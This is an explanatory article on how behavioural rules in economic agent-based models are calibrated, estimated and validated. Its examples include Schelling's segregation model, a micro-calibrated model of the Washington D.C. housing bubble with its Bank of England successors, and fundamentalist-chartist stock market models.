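# Behavioural rules in agent-based models of the economy: how they are calibrated, learned from data and tested

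## What agent-based models are and why their behavioural rules are criticised

An agent-based model is a computer simulation of many separate decision-makers, called agents, whose interactions produce an aggregate outcome such as a price, an unemployment rate or a pattern of settlement. An agent may stand for a household, a firm, a bank or a trader. Each agent follows a behavioural rule, a function or procedure that turns what the agent knows into what it does. *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, Axtell and Farmer's 2025 survey of sixty years of such work, gives examples of rules as general as "seek greater utility" and as specific as cutting prices by 5 per cent whenever inventory exceeds its target.

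The simulation runs in a loop. At each time step the agents gather information and make decisions, and the computer works out the consequences, such as who traded with whom, at what price, and who ran out of cash. These consequences become part of what the agents can observe, and the modeller may add shocks from outside before the agents decide again. *Quantitative agent-based models* (Farmer, 2025) describes this cycle and adds that agents may all decide at once, without knowing what the others have chosen, or take turns, with the computer updating the simulated world after each decision.

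The economist Thomas Schelling devised one of the best-known agent-based models in 1971 to explain racial segregation in American cities. Each agent is a household with a fixed race and a position that can change. At each step, a household moves if the fraction of its neighbours who share its race is below a tolerance threshold. Suppose the threshold is 30 per cent and three of a household's eight neighbours share its race. The fraction is 37.5 per cent, so the household stays. If one of the three is replaced by a household of the other race, the fraction drops to 25 per cent and the first household leaves too. Its move changes the fraction for its old and new neighbours, some of whom may then move as well. Such cascades can produce sharply segregated neighbourhoods, even though every household would have been content to live as a local minority.

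Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona (2024), in *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*, use Schelling's model to illustrate a formal definition. Agent $i$ has variables $x_{i,t}$ that change over time and attributes $a_i$ that do not. The model as a whole may have variables $y_t$, and it has parameters $\theta$, numbers that the modeller must set. The model then defines a probability distribution for the present, given the past:

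$$\{x_{i,t}\}_{i=1}^{N},\; y_t \sim P\big(\{x_{i,\tau<t}\}_{i=1}^{N},\, \{y_{\tau<t}\},\, \{a_i\}_{i=1}^{N},\, \theta\big)$$

In Schelling's case $x$ is position, $a$ is race and $\theta$ is the threshold. The computer calculates today's values from yesterday's, and no equation requires the agents' plans to be consistent with each other. The definition also requires a large number $N$ of distinct agents, which excludes a 1998 asset-pricing model by William Brock and Cars Hommes because it has a continuum of traders of only two to four types. Most economists use the term more loosely, and Farmer himself calls a two-agent model of bank leverage agent-based.

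Most macroeconomists instead use equilibrium models, in which each household or firm makes the best possible choice given its goals and budget, and the modeller solves for the prices at which all these choices are consistent. The standard type is the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. It usually assumes rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about probabilities match the probabilities the model predicts (Richiardi, 2017, *The future of Agent-Based modelling*). An equilibrium model of Schelling's city would give each household a utility function over houses, neighbours and other spending, let it foresee where everyone else would live, and solve for the house prices at which no household wanted to move.

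Agent-based modellers instead assume that agents make decisions with bounded rationality, which Epstein, an early advocate of the method, divides into limited information and limited computing power. The agents mostly use heuristics, or simple rules of thumb, which also make the models feasible to run. Farmer cites the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, who note that with dozens of continuous variables, computing optimal decisions takes years or centuries. Applying a rule of thumb takes almost no time, so a laptop can simulate millions of different agents. Some equilibrium theorists also acknowledge the computational problem. Moll, a macroeconomist at the London School of Economics, argues that the assumption of rational expectations about equilibrium prices has kept economists from tackling questions such as what causes financial crises.

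Agent-based modelling is still marginal in academic economics. In January 2015 Richiardi searched the EconLit database and found 1,062 entries on agent-based models since 1980, against 5,705 on DSGE models and two closely related families. A decade later Farmer reported that American economics departments employed essentially no agent-based modellers and that the top journals were virtually closed to them, although the *Journal of Economic Literature* had solicited the survey he wrote with Robert Axtell. Central banks have been more receptive. The central banks of England, Italy, Hungary and Spain use agent-based models to analyse housing policy, and the Bank of Canada consults one of the whole economy, alongside its conventional models, when it sets monetary policy. Farmer, who co-founded a company that builds such models, blames the mainstream for the neglect. *Why Agent-Based Modeling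 Never Happened in Economics*, a 2022 post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, is harsher. Its author, an economist who had also built agent-based models, had refereed at least a hundred papers on them in five years as an assistant professor and could not recall learning anything from them. The post mostly blames the discipline's turn from theory to measurement, which left little room for models that are hard to test. The difficulty of testing them starts with their behavioural rules.

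### Rules without a common recipe

Economists usually object first that the rules are ad hoc. With optimisation, they can model every decision-maker the same way, by writing down what the agent wants and what it can afford, then solving for the best choice. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona call this a one-size-fits-all approach and acknowledge that bounded rationality has no equivalent. Even in Schelling's very simple rule, no general principle determines whether reluctance should have a sharp threshold or grow by degrees, how many neighbours count, or whether a dissatisfied household takes the nearest empty house or the best one. Richiardi, who wants the method to succeed, reports the complaint that such assumptions return economics to the anarchy that preceded rational expectations.

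Critics often call this "the wilderness of bounded rationality" and credit the phrase to Sims (1980), *Macroeconomics and Reality*. The paper's phrase is the "wilderness of 'disequilibrium economics'", and the passage is about prices that adjust slowly, not bounded rationality. Sims argued that when prices fail to clear the market, a firm's hiring depends on the amount of rationing. Anything that affects people's willingness to work then also affects the firm's behaviour, so the econometrician loses one way to distinguish labour supply from labour demand.

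The wider meaning comes from Thomas Sargent's lectures of October 1992. His *Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics* attributes to Sims a "wilderness" of irrational expectations and bounded rationality. It also gives the explanation that critics now have in mind, which is that assuming equilibrium settles many of a modeller's choices in advance, and a researcher who drops the assumption must choose among many plausible replacements. Sims is an awkward authority to cite in defence of rational expectations, because three pages later he argues that rational expectations undermines econometric identification more deeply than economists had recognised.

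Farmer concedes that the rules are "necessarily" ad hoc, but says modellers can tie them to evidence in several ways. Some rules are obvious, such as a value investor buying assets that look underpriced. Psychologists and sociologists can advise on others, drawing on their experiments, field studies and surveys. Modellers can also estimate rules statistically from records of similar past decisions. They could slow a simulation to human speed, let real people make the agents' decisions, and write rules that imitate what those people did, though Farmer says hardly anyone has tried this. Finally, the agents can learn their own rules. These methods considerably limit the modeller's freedom, but they do not restore a common way of choosing rules, since an expert, a census and a learning algorithm may lead to three different rules for the same household.

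Another reply, from Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, is that optimising models also contain arbitrary choices, hidden in the functions that the agents maximise. DSGE modellers, for instance, choose between two standard forms of household preferences, which differ in whether people work less as they grow richer, and sometimes choose for convenience. Farmer adds that mainstream modellers now include "hand-to-mouth" households, which do not plan over their lifetimes, because the models fit badly without them. Arbitrary choices are therefore common in both kinds of model, which is no reason to trust either. Equilibrium modellers' choices are still more constrained, because they pick from a short list of familiar functions and readers know the alternatives.

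Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona make two practical proposals, which seem more useful than the counter-charge. The first is to replace inessential rules with measurements. For example, a model of the Covid-19 epidemic in New York took people's movements from mobile-phone data instead of inventing rules for commuting or the school run, and used a single parameter for how far fear of infection reduced contacts. The second is to test whether each remaining assumption improves forecasts and drop those that don't.

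### Too many free parameters

Most rules contain parameters, such as Schelling's threshold or the strength with which a trader follows trends. Calibration means choosing their values so that the model's output matches data. A model with ten parameters, each with ten plausible values, has ten billion possible versions, and at least one will probably resemble the data. Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta (2007), in *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, warn that a model may have so many dimensions that it "can generate any result", in which case it explains little more than a random walk would. Extra dimensions also make it harder to see which assumption produced which result. Richiardi lists the same complaint, that with enough degrees of freedom, no observation could show the model to be false.

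How serious this is depends on what the model has to match. For years the usual targets were stylised facts, broad statistical regularities that recur across markets or countries, such as the tendency of volatile trading days to cluster. A flexible model can easily match a handful of such facts. Windrum and colleagues recall that early models of technological change were tested by little more than a cursory comparison of a few simulation runs with some very general facts.

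Conventional macroeconomists also have little data for the number of parameters in their models. Farmer notes that quarterly statistics since the Second World War provide only about 300 observations of each series, and each quarter closely resembles the one before. His student Samuel Wiese found that the standard series compress to about 500 bytes, roughly the size of eighty words of plain text. The Smets–Wouters model, a DSGE model of the kind central banks use, has at least 40 or 50 free parameters. Farmer proposes micro-calibration, in which the modeller sets each rule's parameters from records of individual decisions, without looking at the aggregate series to be explained. This provides far more data, as long as detailed records exist and the modeller can get access to them, which can be difficult because they are often confidential.

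### Different rules, the same pattern

Even when a model closely matches a demanding target, the match may not support the model's behavioural rule. Econometricians call this an identification problem. In Sims's definition, a model is identified if different parameter values imply observably different behaviour. If the total orders of trend-followers equal their number times the strength of their reaction times the last price change, a hundred traders with a strength of 0.2 place the same total orders as fifty with a strength of 0.4. Price data can reveal the product, 20, but not the two numbers separately, however much data there is. A parameter is identifiable when the available data can determine its value. One check is parameter recovery, in which the researcher generates artificial data from known values and sees whether the estimation method finds them again.

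Modellers have some choice over which data they use for calibration. They usually compare moments, summary numbers such as the variance that they compute from both the real and the simulated series. In a labour-market example from Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, a modeller who matches only the unemployment rate and the distribution of wages may learn nothing about how hard people search for jobs. Also matching how long job searches last and how quickly firms fill vacancies makes the search rule much easier to identify.

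The same ambiguity affects whole rules, where it is harder to resolve. Windrum and colleagues point out that Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's 1982 evolutionary growth model reproduces the historical paths of output, capital, labour and wages, but so do conventional growth models with optimising firms. Many different processes also produce the same skewed distribution of firm sizes. Schelling's thresholds could produce a segregated city, but unequal incomes or discrimination by mortgage lenders could produce much the same pattern. Axtell and Farmer describe each simulation run as a sufficiency theorem, meaning it shows that particular starting states and rules lead to a particular outcome. It does not rule out other rules that lead to the same outcome.

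Windrum and colleagues suggest two partial remedies. A modeller can require the model to reproduce many facts at once, which fewer mechanisms can do. Or the modeller can use only rules supported by separate evidence, from detailed records or laboratory experiments, so that the case for the model doesn't rest entirely on matching aggregate data. In 2007, they worried that the data needed for the second remedy hardly existed.

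### The Lucas critique

A rule that was correct for the period a researcher studied can also be wrong for the period a policymaker cares about. This is the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976 against the large statistical models that governments then used. As Sims explains it, a policy is a systematic way of responding to conditions, and people take it into account when they form expectations. If the government changes the policy, expectations change, and relationships estimated under the old policy stop holding. Sims accepted the logic but thought it mattered less in practice, because policymakers mostly carry out an existing policy and seldom choose a new one.

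Schelling's threshold shows how the problem arises for a fixed rule. Suppose households leave when fewer than 30 per cent of their neighbours are like them, partly because they expect others to leave and house prices to fall. If the city insured owners against falling prices, households would lose that motive and tolerate a lower fraction. A modeller who kept the 30 per cent threshold would forecast the effect of the insurance wrongly, even after measuring the threshold perfectly. Agents in an equilibrium model would work out a new best choice under the new policy. This is the main attraction of such models for policy analysis, but it is an advantage only to the extent that real people do the same.

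Farmer answers that fixed rules suffer from the critique only "potentially". Some heuristics, such as an investor buying whatever is underpriced or a firm proceeding by trial and error, produce different behaviour when conditions change. Institutions dictate other rules. Banks that manage risk according to Basel II, an international agreement on bank regulation, will follow its successor when regulators replace it, and the modeller can change the rule accordingly. For the remaining cases, Farmer recommends training learning agents under the old policy and again under the new one. He acknowledges that there are many learning algorithms and that nobody yet knows which resemble people, so the choice of algorithm can also be criticised as arbitrary.

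### Calibration, validation and out-of-sample tests

Validation, which should answer these objections, means checking a calibrated model against evidence that the modeller did not use to calibrate it. Windrum and colleagues describe the aim as judging how well a model represents the unknown process that generated the observed data. A modeller can run a simulation a thousand times with different random numbers to get a distribution of histories, but the real process has produced only one post-war history of the United States to compare them with, and there is no way to tell whether that history was typical.

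Windrum and colleagues compare three procedures that agent-based modellers had developed by 2007. In indirect calibration, the modeller first chooses some stylised facts to reproduce, such as the Beveridge curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when vacancies are high. The modeller then writes rules that match what is known about individual behaviour as closely as possible, simulates the model many times at each combination of parameter values, discards every combination that fails to reproduce the facts, and studies those that remain. If the chosen facts are very general, the procedure eliminates few combinations and proves little.

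In Claudia Werker and Thomas Brenner's procedure, the modeller first uses existing evidence to set the starting conditions and a range for each parameter, with wide ranges where the evidence is poor. The modeller then narrows the ranges by comparing the models with data and, sometimes with the help of historians, looks for what the remaining models have in common. Windrum and colleagues object that this approach favours quantities that have already been measured, whereas how people think about their decisions mostly goes unrecorded.

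"History-friendly" modellers go further and build each model around the historical record of one industry. The first such study modelled the computer industry's shift from mainframes to personal computers, though in practice it followed one company, IBM. These models also have an identification problem, because many combinations of parameters can produce the same history.

Most agent-based work of that period tested models in-sample, judging them by how well they reproduced the past data they were built to explain. An out-of-sample test uses data from a period or setting that was not used to fit the model. Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance*, report substantial advances in validation over the following decade. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona now treat matching stylised facts as the minimum and recommend that modellers calibrate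 on some initial years and forecast later ones where possible. A successful forecast makes it less likely that the match is due to overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in the data for regularities. It is a much weaker response to the Lucas critique if the later years had the same policies as the earlier ones.

Four questions therefore help in judging any behavioural rule, whether a person wrote it or a computer learned it.

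1. Where did the rule come from? The modeller's judgement, household records, a laboratory and a learning algorithm each leave a different amount of freedom.
2. What data did the researchers use to fit it? Records of individual decisions constrain a rule directly. An aggregate series constrains only the combined effect of all the rules in the model.
3. What test did the rule then face, and could a rival rule have passed the same test?
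4. Did anyone test it under changed conditions, such as a new policy, a different market or a crisis that the fitting data did not contain?

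## A housing market whose rules were measured from household records

House prices in Washington, D.C., soared in the early 2000s and then crashed, as they did in much of the United States. Economists disagreed about the role of leverage, meaning how much buyers borrow relative to the price of the house. Edward Glaeser and colleagues argued that it had played no important part in the boom, while John Geanakoplos argued that it had mattered more than interest rates. Geanakoplos, Robert Axtell, Doyne Farmer and Peter Howitt led a team that built an agent-based model of the Washington market. In 2012 a preliminary analysis by Geanakoplos, Axtell and colleagues, *Getting at systemic risk*, pointed to leverage as a cause. *An Agent-Based Model of the Housing Market Bubble in Metropolitan Washington, D.C.* (Axtell, Farmer and colleagues, 2014) then described the model rule by rule. The team measured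 most of the rules from records of household behaviour, so the model is a good test of how far micro-calibration can answer the complaint that rules are ad hoc.

### Households, a bank and a monthly routine

The agents are households and one bank, which stands for all lenders. The area had about 1.6 million households in January 1997. The program can simulate all of them, but this takes many hours. Axtell and colleagues produced their results with one simulated household for every ten real ones, and Farmer mentions smaller runs with 10,000 to 100,000 households. Each house has a fixed quality, drawn from the distribution of prices in 1997, but no location. About 9 per cent of households can become landlords, who buy extra houses and let them out.

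Each step covers one month. The program first adds or removes households and houses to match census figures. The bank then begins foreclosure on any mortgage at least two months in arrears. Next, households act one at a time in random order. Each receives its income, pays its rent or mortgage, decides whether to put its house up for sale, considers refinancing, and may apply for a loan to buy. The bank approves a loan only if it stays below a maximum share of the price and repayments stay below a maximum share of the household's income. At the end of the month, buyers choose in order of budget, largest first, and each takes the best house it can afford. Landlords then consider the remaining houses, and households that failed to buy look for somewhere to rent.

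A household that wants to buy first sets a budget $P$:

$$P=\frac{\varepsilon\,h\,Y^{g}}{\tau+c+L\,r-a\,G}$$

The numerator is what the household will spend on housing in a year. It grows with income $Y$, but since $g$ is 0.56, richer households spend a smaller share of their income. The denominator is the yearly cost of owning one dollar's worth of house. It includes tax and insurance ($\tau$), maintenance ($c$) and interest, which is the average loan-to-value ratio $L$ (the mortgage divided by the price) times the mortgage rate $r$. The household subtracts from this cost a fraction $a$ of $G$, the growth in house prices over the past year, as if it expected some of that growth to continue. The random term $\varepsilon$ makes similar households choose differently. Axtell and colleagues estimated $h$ at 38.8 and $a$ at 0.16.

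With $\varepsilon$ set to 1, a household that earns $100,000 will spend about $24,500 a year on housing. Suppose tax, insurance and maintenance cost 5 per cent of the price each year, the average loan covers 80 per cent of the price and the mortgage rate is 6 per cent. If prices have been flat, owning costs 9.8 cents a year per dollar of house, so the household's budget for a house is about $250,000. If prices rose by 10 per cent last year, the cost drops to 8.2 cents and the budget rises to about $299,000. With flat prices, a cut in the mortgage rate to 5 per cent would raise the budget to only about $272,000. Rising prices therefore increase budgets, which pushes prices up further.

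Landlords also respond to the trend. They estimate the yearly return on their down payment, counting both rent and expected appreciation, and are more likely to buy when it is high. The chance of buying is about 11 per cent at a return of 10 per cent, and 57 per cent at a return of 20 per cent. Axtell and colleagues cite no records for the two parameters that set these probabilities, so this is one of the rules that still rest on judgement.

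### Selling one house

A seller sets the first asking price $p_0$ by looking at similar houses:

$$\ln p_0 = 0.22+0.99\ln \bar p+0.22\ln s-0.01\ln D+\varepsilon$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average list price of the eight houses closest in quality that sold in the past six months, $s$ is the average ratio of sale price to original list price, and $D$ is the average number of days houses spend on the market. Suppose $\bar p$ is $400,000 and houses sell after 30 days for 98 per cent of their original list price. Leaving out the random term, the seller asks about $421,600, a markup of 5.4 per cent. In a slump, when houses sell after 120 days for 90 per cent of the original list price, the same seller would ask about $408,000, a markup of 2 per cent.

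If nobody buys, the seller may cut the price. The program looks up the chance and size of a cut in tables from the listings data, based on how long the house has been for sale and how many times the seller has already cut the price. Farmer summarises the usual pattern as a cut of about 10 per cent after a month or so, repeated until the house sells or the owner withdraws it. The asking price would fall from $421,600 to about $379,400, and a month later to about $341,500. A buyer with a budget of $385,000 can't afford the house in the first month but can in the second. The buyer pays the list price, since the model has no haggling. The seller may not ask less than the outstanding mortgage. An owner who still owed $360,000 could make the first cut but not the second, and the house might stay unsold for months.

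This way of selling, which Farmer calls aspiration-level adaptation, makes prices slow to respond. He reports that at times during the bubble buyers outnumbered sellers by more than ten to one, in both the data and the simulation, and that after the crash sellers outnumbered buyers by as much. A model in which prices always balance supply and demand would not produce these imbalances.

### Fitting each rule to its own records

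Farmer says the team could easily match the price history when it adjusted the parameters to do so. It used micro-calibration to avoid overfitting, and combined the rules only after fitting each one.

The budget rule shows how this worked. Axtell and colleagues took a national survey that follows the same families over time, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, and kept the 4,346 observations of households that had recently bought a home with a mortgage. Nobody can observe a household's desired budget, so they rearranged the formula to put a measurable quantity on the left:

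$$\text{yearly housing cost}=h\,Y^{g}+a\,G\,P$$

The survey recorded income, house value and mortgage payments. They assumed that tax, insurance, maintenance and fees came to 5 per cent of the house's value and searched for the values of $h$, $g$ and $a$ that gave the closest fit. The spread of actual households around the fitted curve then supplied the distribution of the random term. They treated the other rules in much the same way:

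| Decision | Records behind the rule |
|---|---|
| Housing budget | Panel Study of Income Dynamics, 1999–2009 |
| Spending on everything else | Consumer Expenditure Survey, 2010–11 |
| Asking price, price cuts, withdrawal from sale | Washington estate agents' shared listings, 1997–2009 |
| Size of down payment and type of mortgage | Washington mortgage files from the data company CoreLogic |
| Refinancing at a lower rate | National mortgage records, 1997–2010 |
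| Choosing to default | Washington mortgage records, 1997–2010 |
| Rent increases | American Community Survey, 2000–2010 |

These sources cover different people. One records incomes and another records mortgages, but none records how the two combine with savings in a single household. The team therefore ran the simulation for about a hundred years before the 1997 start, so that households could accumulate plausible combinations of house, debt and savings. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona call this a common heuristic and contrast it with newer methods that estimate unobserved states statistically. But Axtell and colleagues found that a moderately higher savings rate, compounded over the century, gave households so much cash that borrowing limits no longer affected them.

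### What the simulated bubble got right and wrong

After the warm-up, the program ran from 1997 with no further adjustment. The team compared nine of its outputs with the Washington data: the Case–Shiller index (a standard measure of house prices), the average sale price, the ratio of sale price to original list price, the number of houses for sale, the number sold, the days on the market, the months it would take to sell all listed houses, the home-ownership rate and the vacancy rate.

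The simulation produced a boom and a crash, but its errors differ between the two published accounts. In the 2014 paper, prices rose only about two-thirds as much as in reality and the bubble burst 18 to 24 months late. In the run that Farmer published in 2025, the bubble peaked before the real one and prices went slightly too high. The difference may come from a later version of the model or from different random numbers. The 2014 paper shows one typical run, not the spread across many runs, so readers can't tell how much of the error is chance. It is safe to conclude that the measured rules can produce a bubble of roughly the right size, with a timing error of perhaps a year or two.

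Results for other features were mixed. In 2014 the number of sales roughly agreed with the data, and the time houses took to sell had the right shape but fluctuated too much. The number of houses for sale followed a false seasonal pattern, because the program added more listings in spring to match the data, while its buyers shopped evenly all year. Home ownership was near 60 per cent in Farmer's run, compared with 65 to 70 per cent in reality. He blames missing data, especially on rents.

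The 2014 paper reports a more serious problem, which is that home ownership fell during the simulated boom. High prices drove people out of the market even as loans became easier to get. If easy credit caused the real boom by letting more people buy, the simulated boom had the wrong mix of buyers. Axtell and colleagues concluded that they needed to model lending limits better.

How impressive the match is also depends on how much historical data the program was given. Farmer calls the final value "in a sense, a 13-year-ahead prediction" but adds that the outside inputs strongly influenced it. These inputs included incomes, interest rates, mortgage types and lending limits, the numbers of households and houses, and people moving in and out of the city. The 2014 version also matched the number of new listings each month to the data. Nobody could have made this forecast in 1997, because it used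 later inputs and the team estimated most of the rules from records that covered the boom itself.

The run was still a real test, because these inputs did not guarantee a bubble. The simulated bubble was sensitive to $a$, the strength of the response to past price growth, and Axtell and colleagues show it for values of 0.08, 0.16 and 0.24. The test would have been stricter if they had also compared their budget rule with a different kind of rule.

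### Replaying the boom with 1997 lending

The team then fixed interest rates and loan-to-value limits at their 1997 levels, first separately and then together. Fixing interest rates made the simulated bubble smaller, fixing loan-to-value limits shrank it much more, and fixing both more or less eliminated it. Farmer later described a stronger effect from lending terms alone. In his account, the bubble almost vanished without any change to interest rates when banks kept issuing the loans of 1997, mostly at fixed rates and with down payments of 20 per cent or more.

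Lending limits have such a strong effect in the model because they determine the down payment a household needs. The household with a budget of $299,000 needs about $60,000 in cash if the bank requires 20 per cent down, and about $30,000 if it requires 10 per cent. With $35,000 in savings, it can buy only under the second limit. A lower interest rate raises its budget but not its savings.

Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona argue that such counterfactuals deserve trust because the model first reproduced what happened under the policies in force. That is a good reason to prefer it to an abstract model of no particular city, but the match provides little evidence about the parts of the system that the team took from the record and held fixed.

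Lending is the most important of these. The program sets the bank's maximum loan-to-value ratio so that three-quarters of the loans made in Washington at the time fall below it. Lenders may have relaxed their terms partly because prices were rising, since a house that gains value is good security for a large loan. If so, the looser terms were partly an effect of the bubble, and freezing them removes that effect as well as a cause. Axtell and colleagues acknowledge that lending should respond to events within the model. They say the same of construction, since the simulated builders put up the historical number of houses even when prices stay low.

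Households may also have behaved differently under stricter lending, which is an example of the Lucas critique. Some would probably have saved more to afford the larger down payment. The spending rule comes from a survey taken in 2010 and 2011 and can't change in this way, even though extra savings can cancel the effect of a borrowing limit, as seen in the warm-up. The trend rule allows some change, because households have less growth to extrapolate in a calmer market, but its weight of 0.16 stays the same.

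For these reasons the simulation supports the claim that leverage mattered more than interest rates, but it does not show that a cap on loans would have prevented the crash. Axtell and colleagues cite independent evidence that helps support the claim about leverage, a study of individual mortgages in which Atif Mian and Amir Sufi traced the bubble to an unprecedented expansion of lending in areas where borrowers had poor credit. The team also planned to model other cities, including Boston and San Francisco, and said that repeated success would justify its approach. Goldstein (2017), in *Rethinking Housing with Agent-Based Models*, developed several related models, also for Washington.

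### The Bank of England's version and its successors

Central banks adopted the model because many of their housing policies apply only to some borrowers. Baptista, Farmer and colleagues rebuilt it at the Bank of England in *Macroprudential policy in an agent-based model of the UK housing market* (2016). Macroprudential policies are rules meant to protect the financial system as a whole, such as a limit on large mortgages. The British version has 10,000 households, each representing 2,700 real ones, and adds inheritance, bidding between buyers and more detailed modelling of landlords.

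Baptista and colleagues kept the equation for the asking price and fitted it to British property listings. The typical price cut was about 5 per cent, and an unsold house had a 6 per cent chance of one in any month. At that rate the average wait for a first cut is nearly 17 months, whereas the Washington sellers Farmer describes cut after about one month. A rule with the same form can therefore need very different parameters in another country, which is a good reason to measure them.

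Some parameters, however, had no suitable records. The team set these so that the whole model matched the average levels of nine housing indicators the Bank monitors, and acknowledged that this was less desirable than micro-calibration. The team did not try to reproduce any particular year.

British households in the model expect half of last year's price growth to continue. The economist John Muellbauer suggested this value, which came from neither source. There is evidence that people extrapolate from recent prices, but the model's results depend heavily on how strongly they do so. When Baptista and colleagues set expected growth to zero, the cycle of booms and busts almost disappeared.

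They then capped most mortgages at 3.5 times the borrower's income and let the bank exceed the cap for 15 per cent of loans. The Bank's actual rule, in force since October 2014, applies the same 15 per cent allowance to loans of 4.5 times income or more. The illustrative cap reduced the standard deviation of house price growth from 1.21 to 1.09. It also increased lending to landlords, whom it did not cover, by nearly 8 per cent. Carro, Hinterschweiger and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneous effects and spillovers of macroprudential policy in an agent-based model*, found a similar side effect with an updated version of the model. Limits on people buying their own homes shifted ownership towards landlords, which also changed the rental market.

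Later work has adapted the model to other countries and linked it to the wider economy. Carro, in *Could Spain be less different?*, recalibrated it for the Bank of Spain and attributed much of the greater swing in Spanish house prices to borrowers' heavy debts relative to their incomes and the value of their homes. Bardoscia, Carro and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of prudential regulation on the UK housing market and economy*, joined the housing market to a model of the whole economy, so that a housing policy could affect jobs and output. In their simulations, a loan-to-income cap sharply lowered house prices relative to income and reduced home ownership, but improved GDP and unemployment.

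Borsos, Carro and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Modeling at Central Banks*, survey this kind of work and conclude that the models complement other tools effectively but have substantial room for improvement. According to Plassard, the Bank of England used agent-based models only to inform its macroprudential policy, a narrower influence than the range of experiments might suggest.

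## Stock market models fitted to price data

The housing modellers could measure many of their rules from household records, but economists who model stock markets seldom have comparable data. They can observe decades of daily prices, but not why each trader bought or sold. So they usually write the trading rules by hand and search for parameter values that make the simulated prices resemble the real ones, instead of setting those values from data on individuals, as in micro-calibration.

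Most of these models have two kinds of trader. Fundamentalists estimate an asset's fundamental value, roughly what its future dividends justify, and buy when the price is below it. Chartists follow the trend, buying when the price has been rising. According to the review *Agent-Based modeling in financial markets* (Choi and Choi, 2026), momentum usually carries the price away from its fundamental value when chartists dominate, and fundamentalists then pull it back. If traders can also switch between the strategies, the simulated market can reproduce the clustering of volatile days.

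### Two models of switching traders

The best-known switching model is the one that Brock and Hommes published in 1998. Let $x_t$ be the gap between the price and the fundamental value. Traders of type $h$ forecast the next gap as $g_h x_{t-1}+b_h$, where $g_h$ is the strength of trend-following and $b_h$ is a constant bias. Their demand for the asset is proportional to

$$z_{h,t} = g_h x_{t-1}+b_h-Rx_t$$

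where $R$ is one plus the interest rate on a safe bond. Traders buy if they expect the asset to beat the bond and sell if they expect it to do worse. A pure fundamentalist has $g_h=b_h=0$, expects the gap to close, and sells whenever the price is too high. A trader with a large $g_h$ expects the gap to last or widen.

Purchases must equal sales, which determines the price. With $n_{h,t}$ as the share of traders of type $h$ and $\epsilon_t$ as random noise,

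$$x_t=\frac{1}{R}\sum_h n_{h,t}\,(g_hx_{t-1}+b_h)+\epsilon_t$$

Traders then move towards whichever type has recently made more money:

$$n_{h,t+1}=\frac{\exp(\beta U_{h,t})}{\sum_k \exp(\beta U_{k,t})},\qquad U_{h,t}=(x_t-Rx_{t-1})\,(g_hx_{t-2}+b_h-Rx_{t-1})$$

The profit $U_{h,t}$ is the asset's latest gain over the bond, multiplied by the amount of the asset that type $h$ held. The intensity of choice $\beta$ sets how strongly traders respond to differences in profit.

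Suppose the interest rate is zero, the gap has risen from 0.10 to 0.11 to 0.13, and the market contains fundamentalists and trend-followers with $g=1.2$ and no bias. The trend-followers had forecast 0.12 and held 0.01 units, so they gained 0.0002. The fundamentalists had bet against the asset and lost 0.0022. The trend-followers' share of the market becomes 57 per cent if $\beta$ is 120, but only 51 per cent if $\beta$ is 10. When $\beta$ is large, so many traders can switch that prices fluctuate chaotically, which Brock and Hommes called a "rational route to randomness".

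The model falls outside Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona's strict definition of an agent-based model, but its simplicity makes it useful for testing estimation methods. *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* (Dyer, Cannon and colleagues, 2022) compares each method's answer with the correct one. This is possible because the exact probability of each price given the earlier ones can be written down, which is impossible for most simulations.

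Reiner Franke and Frank Westerhoff use the same two strategies but do not require purchases to equal sales. In *Structural stochastic volatility in asset pricing dynamics* (Franke and Westerhoff, 2012), the price rises when traders want to buy more than they want to sell. Let $p_t$ be the logarithm of the price and $p^*$ that of the fundamental value, with $f$ marking fundamentalists and $c$ chartists:

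$$p_t=p_{t-1}+\mu\,(n^f_{t-1}d^f_{t-1}+n^c_{t-1}d^c_{t-1})$$

$$d^f_t=\phi\,(p^*-p_t)+\sigma_f\epsilon^f_t,\qquad d^c_t=\chi\,(p_t-p_{t-1})+\sigma_c\epsilon^c_t$$

The parameter $\mu$ is the price impact, or how far one unit of demand moves the price. The parameters $\phi$ and $\chi$ set how aggressively the two groups trade. The noise terms $\epsilon$ represent differences among traders within a group, and their sizes $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_c$ can differ.

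The unequal noise explains why volatile days cluster. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.01, $\sigma_f$ is 0.752 and $\sigma_c$ is 2. If everyone is a fundamentalist, noise moves the price by about 0.75 per cent on a typical day. If four-fifths of traders are chartists, it moves the price by about 1.6 per cent. The proportions of fundamentalists and chartists change gradually, so calm and turbulent periods both persist.

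The share of fundamentalists is $n^f_t=1/(1+\exp(-\beta a_{t-1}))$, where $a_t$ measures how attractive their strategy is. Franke and Westerhoff's variants differ mainly in the formula for $a_t$. In one, it depends on accumulated profits:

$$a_t=\alpha_0+\alpha_w\,(w^f_t-w^c_t)$$

Here $w^f_t$ and $w^c_t$ are running averages of each strategy's gains, and $\alpha_0$ is a fixed predisposition towards fundamentalism. With $\beta=1$, $\alpha_0=2.1$ and equal profits, 89 per cent of traders are fundamentalists. Another variant replaces profit with herding:

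$$a_t=\alpha_0+\alpha_n\,(n^f_t-n^c_t)+\alpha_p\,(p_t-p^*)^2$$

Traders now tend to join the larger group. When the price is far from its fundamental value, the last term pushes them back towards fundamentalism, which keeps the herd from growing without limit.

### Four ways to estimate the parameters

The method of simulated moments starts with a list of moments that the model should match. One common list has seven: the variance of returns, their kurtosis (a measure of how often extreme days occur), and five correlations between returns, or their sizes, on different days. The researcher computes these moments from the real series $y$, simulates the model many times at a candidate $\theta$, and computes the same moments from the simulations. The estimate is the $\theta$ with the smallest weighted distance:

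$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\;\big(m(y)-\hat m(\theta)\big)'\,W\,\big(m(y)-\hat m(\theta)\big)$$

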